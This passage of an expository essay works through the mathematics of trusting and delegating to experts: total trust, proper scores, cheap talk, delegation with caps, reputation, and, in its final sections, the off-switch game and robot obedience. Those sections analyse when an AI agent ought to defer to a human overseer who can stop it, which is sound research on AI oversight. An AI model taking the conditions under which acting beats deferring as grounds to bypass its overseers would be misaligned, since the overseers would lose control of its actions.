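| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The expert will accept the gamble in every state, but the agent expects it to lose 0.26. Trusting the expert on yes-or-no claims does not protect her, because the gamble's value depends on all three probabilities at once.

### Why total trust is equivalent to handing over every decision

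The main theorem of Dorst and colleagues is that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if she satisfies Value. Value requires total trust because, if trust fails for some quantity, there is a threshold t such that her estimate of the quantity, given that the expert's is at least t, is below t. Given a choice between the quantity and a fixed sum just below t, the expert will take the quantity whenever his estimate is at least t. In those cases she would rather have the fixed sum, so she would do better to take it herself. With the humble Ruth and Omar, a ticket that pays 1 if Ruth is better is worth 0.8 to the expert when Omar is better and 0.2 when Ruth is. Given a choice between the ticket and 0.7 in cash, the expert takes the ticket only when it is worthless. The engineer can expect 0.35 from the expert's choice and 0.7 from taking the cash.

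In the other direction, suppose the expert is choosing between any two options. He picks the first if he expects it to do better. If the agent totally trusts him and learns that he expects this, she will expect the first option to do at least as well as the second, so she will endorse his choice. The same holds if he picks the second. A longer argument extends the result to any finite number of options.

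Dorst and colleagues also work out when an expert deserves total trust. Each possible expert's credences must be an average of the other possible experts' credences and the credences that person would have on learning that they were the expert. The agent's credences must also be an average of the possible experts' credences.

Adding a third specialist, Lena, shows what this rules out. Suppose Ruth and Lena each give themselves a probability of 1/2 of being the best of the three and give the other two 1/4 each. Omar gives himself 1/2, Ruth 5/16 and Lena 3/16. An engineer who thinks the three equally likely to be best can totally trust whoever is best. If Omar instead gave Ruth 6/16 and Lena 2/16, nobody could. He would then favour Ruth over Lena by 3 to 1, when even Ruth favours herself over Lena by only 2 to 1. With those probabilities, Omar would accept a gamble that gains 5 if Ruth is best,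 loses 1 if he is and loses 10 if Lena is. Ruth and Lena would decline it. Whoever is best would therefore accept the gamble only if that person is Omar, in which case it loses 1.

### Accuracy and proper scores

An agent might prefer the expert's choices because she expects his opinions to be more accurate. Whether that amounts to total trust depends on how she measures accuracy. A score assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the truth is known, and it is proper if people always minimise their expected penalty by stating their real credence.

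The Brier score, which squares the distance from the truth, is proper. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%. The unsquared distance is not proper, because she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, which gives her a reason to exaggerate.

Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every proper score. The scores have to cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof for all quantities together. He uses scores that penalise a person for each gamble they would wrongly accept or decline, in proportion to the amount at stake.

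A better expected Brier score is not enough to justify handing a decision over to an expert. Suppose an engineer's credence that a bearing is failing is 0.4. She expects the specialist to say "90%" half the time, and she thinks the bearing will be failing in 80% of those cases. Otherwise she expects him to say "40%", and the bearing will be sound. His expected Brier penalty is 0.165, compared with 0.24 for her. But suppose a repair gains 15 if the bearing is failing and loses 85 if it is sound. He will order the repair whenever his credence is 90%, so she expects to lose 2.5 by letting him decide, whereas she would lose nothing by leaving the machine alone.

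The Brier score does not reflect this because it averages over many possible decisions. Suppose a repair gains 1 − c if the bearing is failing and loses c if it is sound, so it is worth making only if the chance of failure is above c. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, someone who acts on a credence of p falls short of the perfect choice on average by half the Brier score, which is (1 − p)²/2 if the bearing is failing and p²/2 if it is sound. Other proper scores correspond to other mixtures of decisions, so an agent who wants the expert to do well on every decision has to consider all proper scores. If the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy, as some philosophers hold, then expecting an expert to be more accurate does not justify handing over every decision.

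It may justify handing over a batch of them. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that total trust is rare in practice, and that an agent can instead compare expected losses over the decisions she is likely to face. If the engineer expects the even spread of repairs just described, she gains 0.0375 per machine by leaving them all to the overconfident specialist. He does better than she would when c is between 0.4 and 0.8, worse when c is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the same otherwise. She would gain slightly more by telling him not to make any repair with c above 0.8.

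### Trust within one subject

Most experts deserve deference only on some questions. The essay *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster who has no doubts about her own expertise. The table shows her record as counts over 60 days.

| Forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

Someone who hears "75%" should have a credence of only 0.7 in rain, so she does not follow Reflection. But she totally trusts the forecaster about rain. For instance, if she learns that the forecast is at least 75%, she should expect rain on 18 days out of 24, which is exactly 75%.

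Suppose the engineer has to decide each morning whether to cover the stock in the factory yard, which gains 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it stays dry. On her own, with a credence of 0.4 in rain, she would never cover it. The forecaster would cover it on the 24 days when the forecaster's credence is 75% or more, for a total gain of 72. The forecaster is overconfident on 20 of those days, but the four days when she is certain gain more than the other 20 lose. If the engineer could hear each forecast before deciding, she would cover the stock only on those four days and gain 112.

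This is consistent with a result mentioned by Dorst and colleagues, that Value and Reflection coincide for experts without self-doubt. That result concerns experts one trusts on everything, including decisions whose payoffs depend on the expert's own opinion. Suppose the covering decision arises only on days when the forecast is 75%. The forecaster would cover the stock on all 20 days, for a total loss of 40. The engineer should not hand over that decision, even though she totally trusts the forecaster about rain.

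Trusting the forecaster about rain also does not justify handing over a decision that depends on something else too, such as whether a truck will arrive to collect the stock. The engineer can use the forecast for the rain and her own credence for the truck. Trusting a forecaster on several yes-or-no questions does not imply trusting that forecaster on a whole subject. For example, the three states in the earlier counterexample could be dry weather, light rain and heavy rain.

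It is less clear whether total trust about a subject always justifies handing over every decision within it. The argument still works for decisions between two options. Dorst and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that the result also holds for decisions with more options.

### Matching an expert one claim at a time

In *Local and global deference*, Gallow (2023) uses "local" in a different sense. An agent defers locally if it adopts the expert's credence in any single claim on learning that credence, and globally if it adopts all the expert's credences on learning all of them. Global deference implies local deference, but a 1988 example from Haim Gaifman shows that an agent can defer locally without deferring globally.

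The example has three equally likely states arranged in a circle. In each state, the expert gives probability 1/2 to the actual state and 1/2 to the next. Take the claim that the state is 1 or 2. The expert's credence in it is 1/2 if the actual state is 2 or 3, so an agent who learns only that credence should also have a credence of 1/2. The agent should match the expert's credence in the same way for any other single claim. But if she learns all the expert's credences, she can work out the actual state with certainty, while the expert's credence in that state is still 1/2.

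Gallow proves that, with at most countably many states, the two kinds of deference differ only for experts whose credences contain a circle of this kind with three or more states. He argues that philosophers can ignore this exception because it is so fragile. Suppose someone flips a fair coin that has nothing to do with the states. Consider the claim that the state is 1, or that it is 2 and the coin landed heads. The expert's credence in this claim is 1/4 only in state 2. Given that state, the agent's credence in the claim would be 1/2, so the match fails, even though an irrelevant coin should not affect whether an expert deserves deference.

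His result does not remove the difference between trust and Reflection in the forecaster's case, because it concerns agents who match the expert on every claim, including claims about the expert's own opinions. The engineer does not match the forecaster even on rain.

Matching also becomes difficult with more than one expert. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson, 2026) describes a result Gallow proved in 2018. Suppose an agent would match either of two experts on a claim if she heard only that one, and she thinks they may disagree. Then she cannot plan to settle every disagreement by averaging their credences with fixed weights. Snow Zhang showed that if the experts have only finitely many possible credences, she also cannot plan to settle every disagreement by adopting a credence strictly between theirs.

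Weatherson shows that such a plan can work if there are infinitely many possibilities. In his example, an agent considers whether the sum of three random numbers is positive. One expert knows the first number, the other knows the first two, and the agent does not know which expert is which. Her credence should fall between theirs but closer to the more extreme one, because the expert who holds it is more likely to be the one who knows two numbers.

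### Limits of the theorem

Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust and Value are equivalent, but only for finitely many possible states and options. Weatherson shows that without those limits, either can hold while the other fails. In one case, total trust holds but Value fails. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and if that takes i flips, the expert learns only that it took at least i. For every whole number n, there is an option that pays 2^n if there are more than n flips and nothing otherwise. The agent values each option at 1. But if there are i flips, the expert can rationally choose option i, because no other option looks better to him, and it pays nothing. In the other case, Value holds but total trust fails, because of a state with probability zero. Weatherson concedes that models with unlimited payoffs may not be useful, and an engineer choosing among a few repairs has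 little reason to worry about either case.

A more practical limit is that the theorem assumes the options do not depend on what the expert thinks. Suppose a seller can tell how confident the expert is, and offers a ticket that pays 1 if Ruth is better, priced just below the most the expert would pay. With the original pair, the expert pays about 0.9 when Ruth is better, for a gain of 0.1, and about 0.2 when Omar is better, for a loss of 0.2. The engineer expects to lose about 0.05 per ticket, even though she totally trusts the expert.

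The expert may also have options that the agent lacks. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, two people have the same beliefs and aims, but one decides whether to open each of three boxes, and the other decides about those three and two more. Both extra boxes are worth opening, so the average expected payoff per box rises from 0.67 to 1.9. If neither had been worth opening, the average would have fallen to 0.4. Total trust concerns only how well someone chooses from a given set of options, so the engineer has to judge separately what options the specialist will have.

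Finally, Value compares the expert's choice with the choice the agent would make without hearing from him. If she can hear his credences for free before deciding, she will do at least as well as if she handed over the decision, because she can always work out what he would choose and do the same. Herrmann and colleagues describe an underconfident rain expert whose credence in rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent thinks both credences are equally likely, and she is sure that it will rain if he says 0.6 and stay dry if he says 0.4. The table gives her expected payoff from the chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains.

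| Price of ticket | She decides alone | He decides | She hears him, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

She can hand over the decision at any price without expecting to lose by it, but at 0.20 and 0.90 she would do better to hear him first. If hearing him cost her 0.08 each time, it would be worth it only for the ticket at 0.20, and she could leave the other two decisions to him.

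## Allowing for an expert whose aims differ from one's own

The engineer could leave decisions to the specialist because he wanted exactly what she wanted, but few experts share the aims of the person they advise so completely. A specialist whose firm bills by the hour may sincerely want her machines to run well and still lean towards recommending more work than they need. If she knows this, she will discount his advice, and if he knows that she will, he may change it.

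### Why a biased expert's advice becomes vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this problem for advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. In their standard example, the right decision is a number x between 0 and 1. Here x can be the amount of work a machine needs, from 0 for leaving it alone to 1 for a complete overhaul. The specialist knows x, and the engineer thinks every value equally likely. If she orders an amount a, her loss is (a − x)². The specialist's loss is (a − x − b)², so he always wants b more work than is right. Both of them know his bias, b.

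Suppose b is 0.05. If she believed his report, he would report x + 0.05. If she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, he would report x + 0.10. However much she subtracted, he would add the same amount to his report, so she could never remove the bias this way. The engineer could correct a weather model that ran two degrees warm because the model's forecasts did not change in response to the correction.

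The expert can still tell the agent something if he speaks in broad categories. Each message covers an interval of values of x, and she orders the amount in the middle of it. He will report the interval honestly only if he is indifferent between two neighbouring messages when x is exactly on the boundary between them. Let the lower interval have length l and the upper one length h. His preferred amount is b above the boundary, so it is l/2 + b from the lower midpoint and h/2 − b from the upper one. These distances are equal only if h = l + 4b.

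Each interval must therefore be 0.2 longer than the one below it. At most three such intervals fit between 0 and 1, because if there were four, even with the lowest having no length, the other three would add up to 1.2.

| Work the machine needs | His message | Work she orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "Light" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "Moderate" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "Heavy" | 0.73 |

Her expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she ignores him and always orders 0.5. His advice is most precise when he recommends little work, which is the recommendation she has least reason to suspect.

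The bias doesn't even get him more work. She orders the right amount on average, so the only effect of his bias is to destroy information, which costs him as well as her. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain conditions, the agent does better as the two sets of aims become more alike, provided both sides settle on the most informative set of messages available. They may not. If she expects his words to mean nothing, he has no reason to choose them carefully, and the advice is worthless however small the bias. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a sound proof.)

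### Letting the expert choose

If the engineer lets the specialist decide, he will order x + 0.05 every time. Her loss is then the square of his bias, 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of her loss from listening. He uses everything he knows, and in exchange she accepts a small error that is always in the same direction. He gains too, because he gets exactly what he wants.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the example and finds that the agent does better by delegating to the expert than by communicating with him whenever he could have told her anything at all. Dessein shows that delegating to a better-informed expert is the better choice well beyond this example, as long as the conflict between the two is not too large relative to the agent's uncertainty.

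The last column of the table adds a limit on what the expert may order.

| Bias | Messages possible | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating | Loss from delegating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
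| 0.40 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, so she learns nothing from the expert's advice. Delegating is still better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29, where its square equals 0.083. Above about 0.29, she should decide alone unless she can limit his choices.

These results differ from the earlier finding that an agent who can hear an expert's opinion for free does at least as well as one who hands him the decision, because that finding assumed that what he tells her doesn't depend on what she will do with it. Here it does, and he will tell her more if she can't act on it.

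Delegating therefore works only if she really gives up control. When he orders 0.65, she can work out that the machine needs 0.60, and she will be tempted to step in. If he expects her to, he will disguise his choice, and she will be left with cheap talk again. This may be why Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the agent worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Dessein also identifies cases in which she does best by giving control to an intermediary.

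#### Setting limits in advance

An agent who can commit to limiting the expert's choices can improve on simple delegation. In this example, the best rule is a cap at 1 − b. With a bias of 0.05, the specialist may order anything up to 0.95. He orders that maximum whenever the machine needs 0.90 or more, and because the average need in that range is also 0.95, the cap removes his bias there on average. This lowers her loss only slightly, from 0.0025 to 0.0023, but caps matter more as the bias grows. With a suitable cap, delegating remains better than deciding alone up to a bias of 0.5. She has to know the bias to set the cap correctly.

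### When the ranking changes

The example assumes that the expert knows x exactly, that everyone knows his bias, that the agent knows nothing, and that nobody pays for the advice.

The expert's knowledge matters least in choosing between delegating to him and listening to his advice. Suppose the specialist's reading is exactly right 80% of the time and meaningless otherwise, and he can't tell when it is right. With a bias of 0.05, the engineer's loss rises to 0.033 if she delegates and 0.043 if she listens, so delegating is still better. Ottaviani reaches the same ranking for fallible experts in general. However, she should tolerate less bias from an expert who knows less. She should stop delegating freely to this specialist once his bias passes 0.23, compared with 0.29 for an expert who is always right.

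The direction of the bias matters more. If the specialist is equally likely to want 0.05 too much or 0.05 too little, and the decision-maker doesn't know which, she has no reason to adjust his recommendation up or down, so he has no reason to exaggerate in anticipation. Ottaviani shows that in one equilibrium he recommends what he wants, within limits of 0.05 and 0.95, and she follows the recommendation. Her loss is 0.0023, as low as under the best delegation rule and slightly lower than if she let him decide freely.

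The ranking also depends on the decision being a matter of degree. In the original repair case, the engineer has only two options. A repair has an expected payoff of 44.7 if the 0.8 specialist thinks the bearing is failing and −35.5 if he thinks it is sound. Suppose a parts supplier pays him a commission of 20 for every repair, and he cares about the engineer's payoff as much as his own. He will still recommend a repair only when he thinks the bearing is failing, because 20 does not make up for a loss of 35.5. Listening and delegating are then both worth 17 to her, the same as without the commission. If the commission were above 35.5, he would recommend a repair every time. His advice would be worth nothing, and delegating to him would lose her 5 per machine.

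Some advice can also be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an expert can hide evidence but can't falsify it. If the specialist could show the engineer any worn parts, she could treat his failure to do so as a sign that there were none.

### Fees and commissions

The engineer may not know whether the specialist is on commission. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he is, and that the commission would make him always say "failing". If he says "failing", her credence should rise from 0.3 to 0.50, instead of the 0.63 that an honest verdict would justify. That is still above 1/3, so she should repair the machine. His advice is worth 12.6 on average instead of 17, and it keeps some value until the chance that he is on commission reaches about 77%. If he says "sound", she can trust it as much as an honest verdict, because a specialist on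 commission would never say it.

She could pay him to be honest. In the cheap-talk example, he will report x truthfully if she acts on his report and pays him 2b × (1 − x). With a bias of 0.05, he gets 0.10 for reporting that a machine needs no work and nothing for reporting that it needs a complete overhaul. Exaggerating by a small amount d would gain him 0.10d − d² from the extra work but cost him 0.10d in pay. She gets perfect information but pays 0.05 on average, which is three times her loss from listening without paying and 20 times her loss from delegating. Honesty would be much cheaper if she could charge him for recommending too much work.

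Commissions are puzzling if clients are sophisticated. A supplier who pays a specialist a commission makes the specialist's advice vaguer but sells no more on average, because clients allow for the commission. Ottaviani's explanation is that some clients are naive and take recommendations literally. Suppose half of a specialist's clients are naive and he can't tell which. If his bias is 0.05, he recommends 0.10 more work than each machine needs. The sophisticated clients subtract 0.10 and learn exactly how much work their machines need. The naive clients order too much and lose 0.01 each, four times what they would lose if all clients were naive.

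The naive clients keep the advice informative because if the expert exaggerated too far, they would order more work than even he wants. He exaggerates more when fewer clients are naive. If only one client in ten is naive, he overstates by 0.50 and each naive client loses 0.25, so the average loss over all clients is 0.025, ten times what it is when everybody is naive. Teaching some clients to be sceptical can therefore hurt those who remain naive more than it helps those who learn. But this calculation allows recommendations and orders above a complete overhaul, and Ottaviani suspects that the conclusion may fail if orders must stay between 0 and 1.

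### Experts who build up trust in order to spend it

An expert who expects to be consulted again has a reason to be honest now, whatever his aims. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent who is unsure of an expert's motives and can judge them only by what he does. The expert becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The theory helps explain why long-term relationships can survive without binding contracts, but it also describes when an expert gains by using his reputation to deceive.

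Suppose the specialist would earn 10 from each of 20 further jobs if the engineer kept trusting him, but a lie would end the relationship. Lying would then lose him 200, so he will be honest on a job where lying would gain him 50 and dishonest on one where it would gain him 300. On the last job he has no future earnings to lose, so he will lie for any gain.

A long record of honesty on small jobs may therefore say little about what he will do on a large one. If the engineer starts with a credence of 0.5 that he is honest, and a dishonest specialist would never bother to lie on small jobs, ten accurate answers leave her at 0.5. If a dishonest specialist would have lied on each of them with a probability of 0.2, and she would have caught him, the same ten answers raise her credence to 0.90. She learns about his motives only from cases where he had something to gain by lying. (An expert who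 was sound and later ceases to be is a separate problem, because his past honesty may have been real.)

An expert who misleads on purpose is harder to catch if he also makes honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to experts with imperfect information, and shows that an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. An honest specialist with a reliability of 0.8 makes four mistakes in 20 cases on average. An equally reliable specialist who reverses his verdict in a tenth of cases, when it suits him, would make about five. The engineer could not tell from 20 cases which specialist was honest.

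### Honest experts who avoid looking biased

Reputation can also distort the advice of an expert who wants exactly what the agent wants. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and give less weight to her advice on other questions. She may recommend affirmative action just to protect her influence.

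In Morris's model, the adviser is either good, sharing the decision-maker's aims, or bad, always pushing in one direction. In the engineer's case, a bad specialist would always say "failing". Suppose half of the machines are failing, a good specialist is right three times in four, and the engineer's credence that her specialist is good is 0.5. After hearing his verdict, she opens the machine and revises that credence.

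| His verdict | What she finds | Her credence that he is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | Either | 1.00 |
| "Failing" | Failing | 0.43 |
| "Failing" | Sound | 0.20 |

The specialist's reputation falls if he says "failing", even if he is right, because bad specialists say it more often than good ones. His reputation rises if he says "sound", even if he is wrong.

A good specialist who has seen signs of a fault must therefore weigh this decision against later ones. In the model, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a failing bearing and 0 for a sound one. With the figures above, if the specialist falsely says "sound", he adds about 0.222 to her expected loss now, but reduces her expected loss on one later decision by about 0.019 because she will trust him more. He will lie if the later decision matters more than about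 12 times as much as this one.

This can spread until the advice is useless. If good specialists sometimes say "sound" after seeing a fault, the engineer gives the word less weight, so saying it falsely does less damage and becomes more tempting. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the adviser conveys no information now. However, the loss falls on decisions that are relatively unimportant. If the present decision matters more to the agent than the later one, a good adviser can be honest about both.

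Reputations also do the engineer some good, so ignoring them altogether would not always help her. They make bad specialists lie less and help her learn whom to trust later. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the case. She can reduce the harm by asking for evidence that she can verify afterwards, since honest specialists could then prove what they saw. The harm is also smaller if a bad specialist is equally likely to lean either way, because neither verdict then looks suspicious.

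#### Experts who want to look competent

An expert may care more about seeming competent than about seeming impartial. Schulte and Felgenhauer (2016), in *Preselection and Expert Advice*, study projects whose quality becomes known only if someone carries them out. A mediocre expert then has a reason to recommend rejection, because nobody will find out whether he was wrong.

The engineer creates the same incentive if she opens a machine only when the specialist says it is failing. Suppose 30% of machines are failing, and there is a 60% chance that he is excellent (always right) and a 40% chance that he is mediocre (right 70% of the time). When a mediocre specialist sees signs of a fault, there is a 50% chance that the machine is failing. Suppose also that the engineer expects both types to answer candidly. If he says "failing", she will open the machine, and her credence that he is excellent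 will be 0.68 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong, for an average of 0.34. If he says "sound", she will not open it, and her credence will be 0.64. If she opened every machine, either answer would give him an average of 0.34, so he would have no reason to hide the signs of a fault.

Schulte and Felgenhauer also warn against screening cases before consulting the expert. An expert who knows that he sees only promising projects will infer that the decision-maker already likes them, and a mediocre expert becomes more willing to recommend them. The researchers identify conditions under which this worsens the advice so much that the decision-maker would prefer to be unable to screen. Promising not to screen doesn't help, because the expert can't see whether she kept her promise.

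### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Economists who compare delegation with advice usually assume that the agent knows the expert's bias. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption in a framework for deciding when to delegate to AI systems, although the mathematics applies to any expert. In their framework, the agent may be uncertain about three features of the expert: his accuracy (how good his beliefs are), his alignment (how closely his aims match the agent's), and his reach (the range of options and problems open to him).

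#### Delegating everything

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the expert's aims may differ from the agent's, handing over every decision requires more than total trust. It requires that if the agent learned exactly what the expert believes and wants, he would share any preference she then had between two options. It follows that if he thinks one event more probable than another, she must not think it less probable after learning this.

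The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that she should not hand over. Suppose that if the specialist turned out to be on commission, he would favour a repair that she would oppose. She can imagine a choice between two contracts that differ only if he is on commission, in which case one orders the repair and the other does not. If he is on commission, he will pick the repair contract and she will be worse off. Otherwise, the choice makes no difference. A single disagreement is therefore enough to show that she should not defer to him on every decision.

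The theorem assumes that the expert is certain of his own beliefs and aims, that he might choose either of two options when he is indifferent between them, and that options can be combined freely to make new ones, as in the two contracts. His aims need not match the agent's in every respect, since an expert who cares half as much as she does about everything will still rank all the options as she does. But a specialist who values every repair at 5 more than she does fails the test, because he would order a repair with an expected payoff to her of −3.

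#### Delegating some things

The same specialist causes no trouble in the original repair case, because the only repairs he considers there have expected payoffs of 44.7 and −35.5, and adding 5 does not change the sign of either. If an agent delegates a limited set of decisions, the expert's aims need only match hers closely enough that he makes those decisions as she would want, or that his better information outweighs the mistakes she expects him to make.

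Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with boxes that Alice or her expert, Bob, can open or leave shut. They score Alice and Bob by adding the payoffs at stake in wrong choices and subtracting those at stake in right ones. Several of their totals contain mistakes, which also appear in the 2026 conference version, so the figures below are recalculated as expected payoffs.

In one example, a box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. Bob looks into a second box and learns one amount that the first does not hold. But he is equally likely to value opening the first box at 4 more than Alice does or at 3 less.

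| Amount Bob rules out | Expected payoff of opening | Best choice for Alice | Bob's choice if he adds 4 | Bob's choice if he subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Open | Open | Open |
| 3 | 1.5 | Open | Open | Leave shut |
| 8 | −1.0 | Leave shut | Open | Leave shut |
| Average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

On her own, Alice would always open the box, for an expected payoff of 2.00. Delegating to Bob would give her 1.92, the average of his two columns, so she should not delegate. The paper reaches the same conclusion but greatly overstates the margin, because its total for Bob leaves out two of his correct choices. If Alice could see what Bob saw, her expected payoff would be 2.33.

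Bob's advice would not help her if she could not verify it. If he adds 4, he always wants her to open the box. If he subtracts 3, he wants her to leave it shut whenever he has ruled out 3 or 8. A recommendation to leave it shut would therefore mean that he had ruled out one of those amounts, and opening would still gain her 0.25 on average. She would ignore him and get 2.00, although knowing what he saw would be worth 0.33 to her.

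The example also shows how much misalignment Alice could accept. If Bob added less than 1 or subtracted less than 1.5, he would make the best choice for her in every case, and delegating would give her the full 2.33.

#### An example in which the fee is too high

In another example, the box is equally likely to hold −400, 25, 100 or 225. Opening it has an expected payoff of −12.5, so on her own Alice would leave it shut and get 0. Bob again rules out one amount, but he values each payoff at the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, so −400 counts as −20 and 225 as 15. He charges 50.

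| Amount Bob rules out | Expected payoff of opening | Expected value to Bob | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 116.7 | 10.0 | Open |
| 25 | −25.0 | 1.7 | Open |
| 100 | −50.0 | 0 | Leave shut |
| 225 | −91.7 | −1.7 | Leave shut |

Before the fee, delegating is worth (116.7 − 25.0)/4, or about 22.9. With the fee of 50, Alice would lose about 27.1 on average by delegating, so Herrmann and colleagues are wrong to conclude that she should. Even if Bob charged her only when he opened the box, she would lose about 2.1. The paper's main-text score for Bob leaves out the fee, and the gap between his score and Alice's is twice the difference in their expected payoffs.

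No expert with Bob's information would be worth that fee. If he shared Alice's aims exactly, he would open the box only after ruling out −400, and delegating to him would be worth 29.2. Taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so Bob opens the box after ruling out 25, when Alice would want it shut. The paper nevertheless credits his aversion to risk with protecting her from the loss of 400.

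#### When reach outweighs alignment

An expert can also be worth having because he has access to better options. In the earlier example with two extra boxes, Alice could give up as much as 1.23 per box for the wider choice and still come out ahead. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could gain even by delegating to someone trying to hurt her, if his worst option were better for her than her own best one. But a wider choice can just as easily harm her, since some of the expert's options may be far worse than any of hers.

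An agent who can't estimate these quantities in advance could try delegating and see how well it works. In the researchers' preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm correctly learned whether to delegate, as long as the payoffs did not vary too much. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

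## Predicting what follows from asking or deferring

An expert can affect a decision without making all of it. The engineer might draw up a repair plan and send it to the specialist, who can only approve it or stop it. Before she sends it, she has to predict which he will do, because she can't go ahead if he stops it.

### Proposing an act that the expert can stop

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice for a robot and a human who can switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model fits any agent who can leave a decision to someone else. The agent is considering an act whose payoff, U, she doesn't know. She can act at once and get U, do nothing and get 0, or propose the act and wait. If she waits, she gets U if the expert approves and 0 if he stops her. He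 knows U but can't tell her what it is, and both want the highest possible payoff.

If the expert never errs, proposing is at least as good as the other two options, because he will stop the act only if it would do harm. Proposing is strictly better if the agent thinks the act could be good or harmful, even if she is almost sure that it is good. This advantage depends on his decision being linked to the payoff. If lightning tripped the switch instead, it would be as likely to stop a good act as a bad one, and she would do at least as well by choosing for herself.

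Now suppose the expert makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the payoff. Let G be the average payoff if harmful outcomes count as 0, and let L be the average harm if good outcomes count as 0. Acting is then worth G − L. Proposing is worth (1 − e)G − eL, because he stops some good acts and lets some harmful ones through. Proposing beats acting if

e < L / (G + L)

Suppose the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then G = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) and L = G − μ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, G is 0.698 and L is 0.198, so she should propose if the expert errs less than 22% of the time. The table keeps the mean at 0.5 and changes the standard deviation.

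| Spread of her beliefs | Chance that the act is harmful | Gain from proposing if the expert never errs | Error rate below which proposing beats acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 40% | 0.573 | 35% |
| 1.00 | 31% | 0.198 | 22% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 0.042 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.4% |

If an expert errs 10% of the time and the spread is 1, proposing to him is worth 0.61 and acting is worth 0.50. If the spread falls to 0.25, proposing is worth only 0.45, while acting is still worth 0.50 because the agent's average estimate hasn't changed. The expert is as accurate as before, but he now has few harmful acts to stop and still stops a tenth of the good ones. An agent therefore has less reason to defer to a fallible expert as it grows more confident.

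The kind of error matters too. Wängberg and colleagues let the expert's error rate differ between good and harmful acts. If he stops good acts with probability e₁ and approves harmful ones with probability e₂, proposing beats acting when e₁G < (1 − e₂)L. If he never stopped a good act, proposing would beat acting even if he approved half of the harmful ones.

Experts may also err mostly when little is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. Suppose the expert misjudges the payoff by a random amount and approves any proposal whose payoff looks positive to him. With a spread of 0.25, the agent should propose as long as the expert's misjudgments have a standard deviation below about 0.12. At 0.12, the expert chooses wrongly in about 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the table.

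Some experts fall well short of even the looser standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make an agent propose more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. This worked in the researchers' simulations, but the agent earned less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

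Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version in which each side has private information. Letting the two sides communicate more never lowers their expected payoff, but a limited exchange can make the agent defer less. For instance, if the specialist can text the engineer one word about what he has seen, she may combine it with her own readings and go ahead without him.

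### Following orders or working out the aim behind them

An expert's repeated orders reveal what he wants, so an agent can use the earlier orders to judge the latest one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this. In each round, the expert orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent sees the features but not the weights. The expert knows the weights but sometimes fails to order the best action, though he seldom orders one that is much worse.

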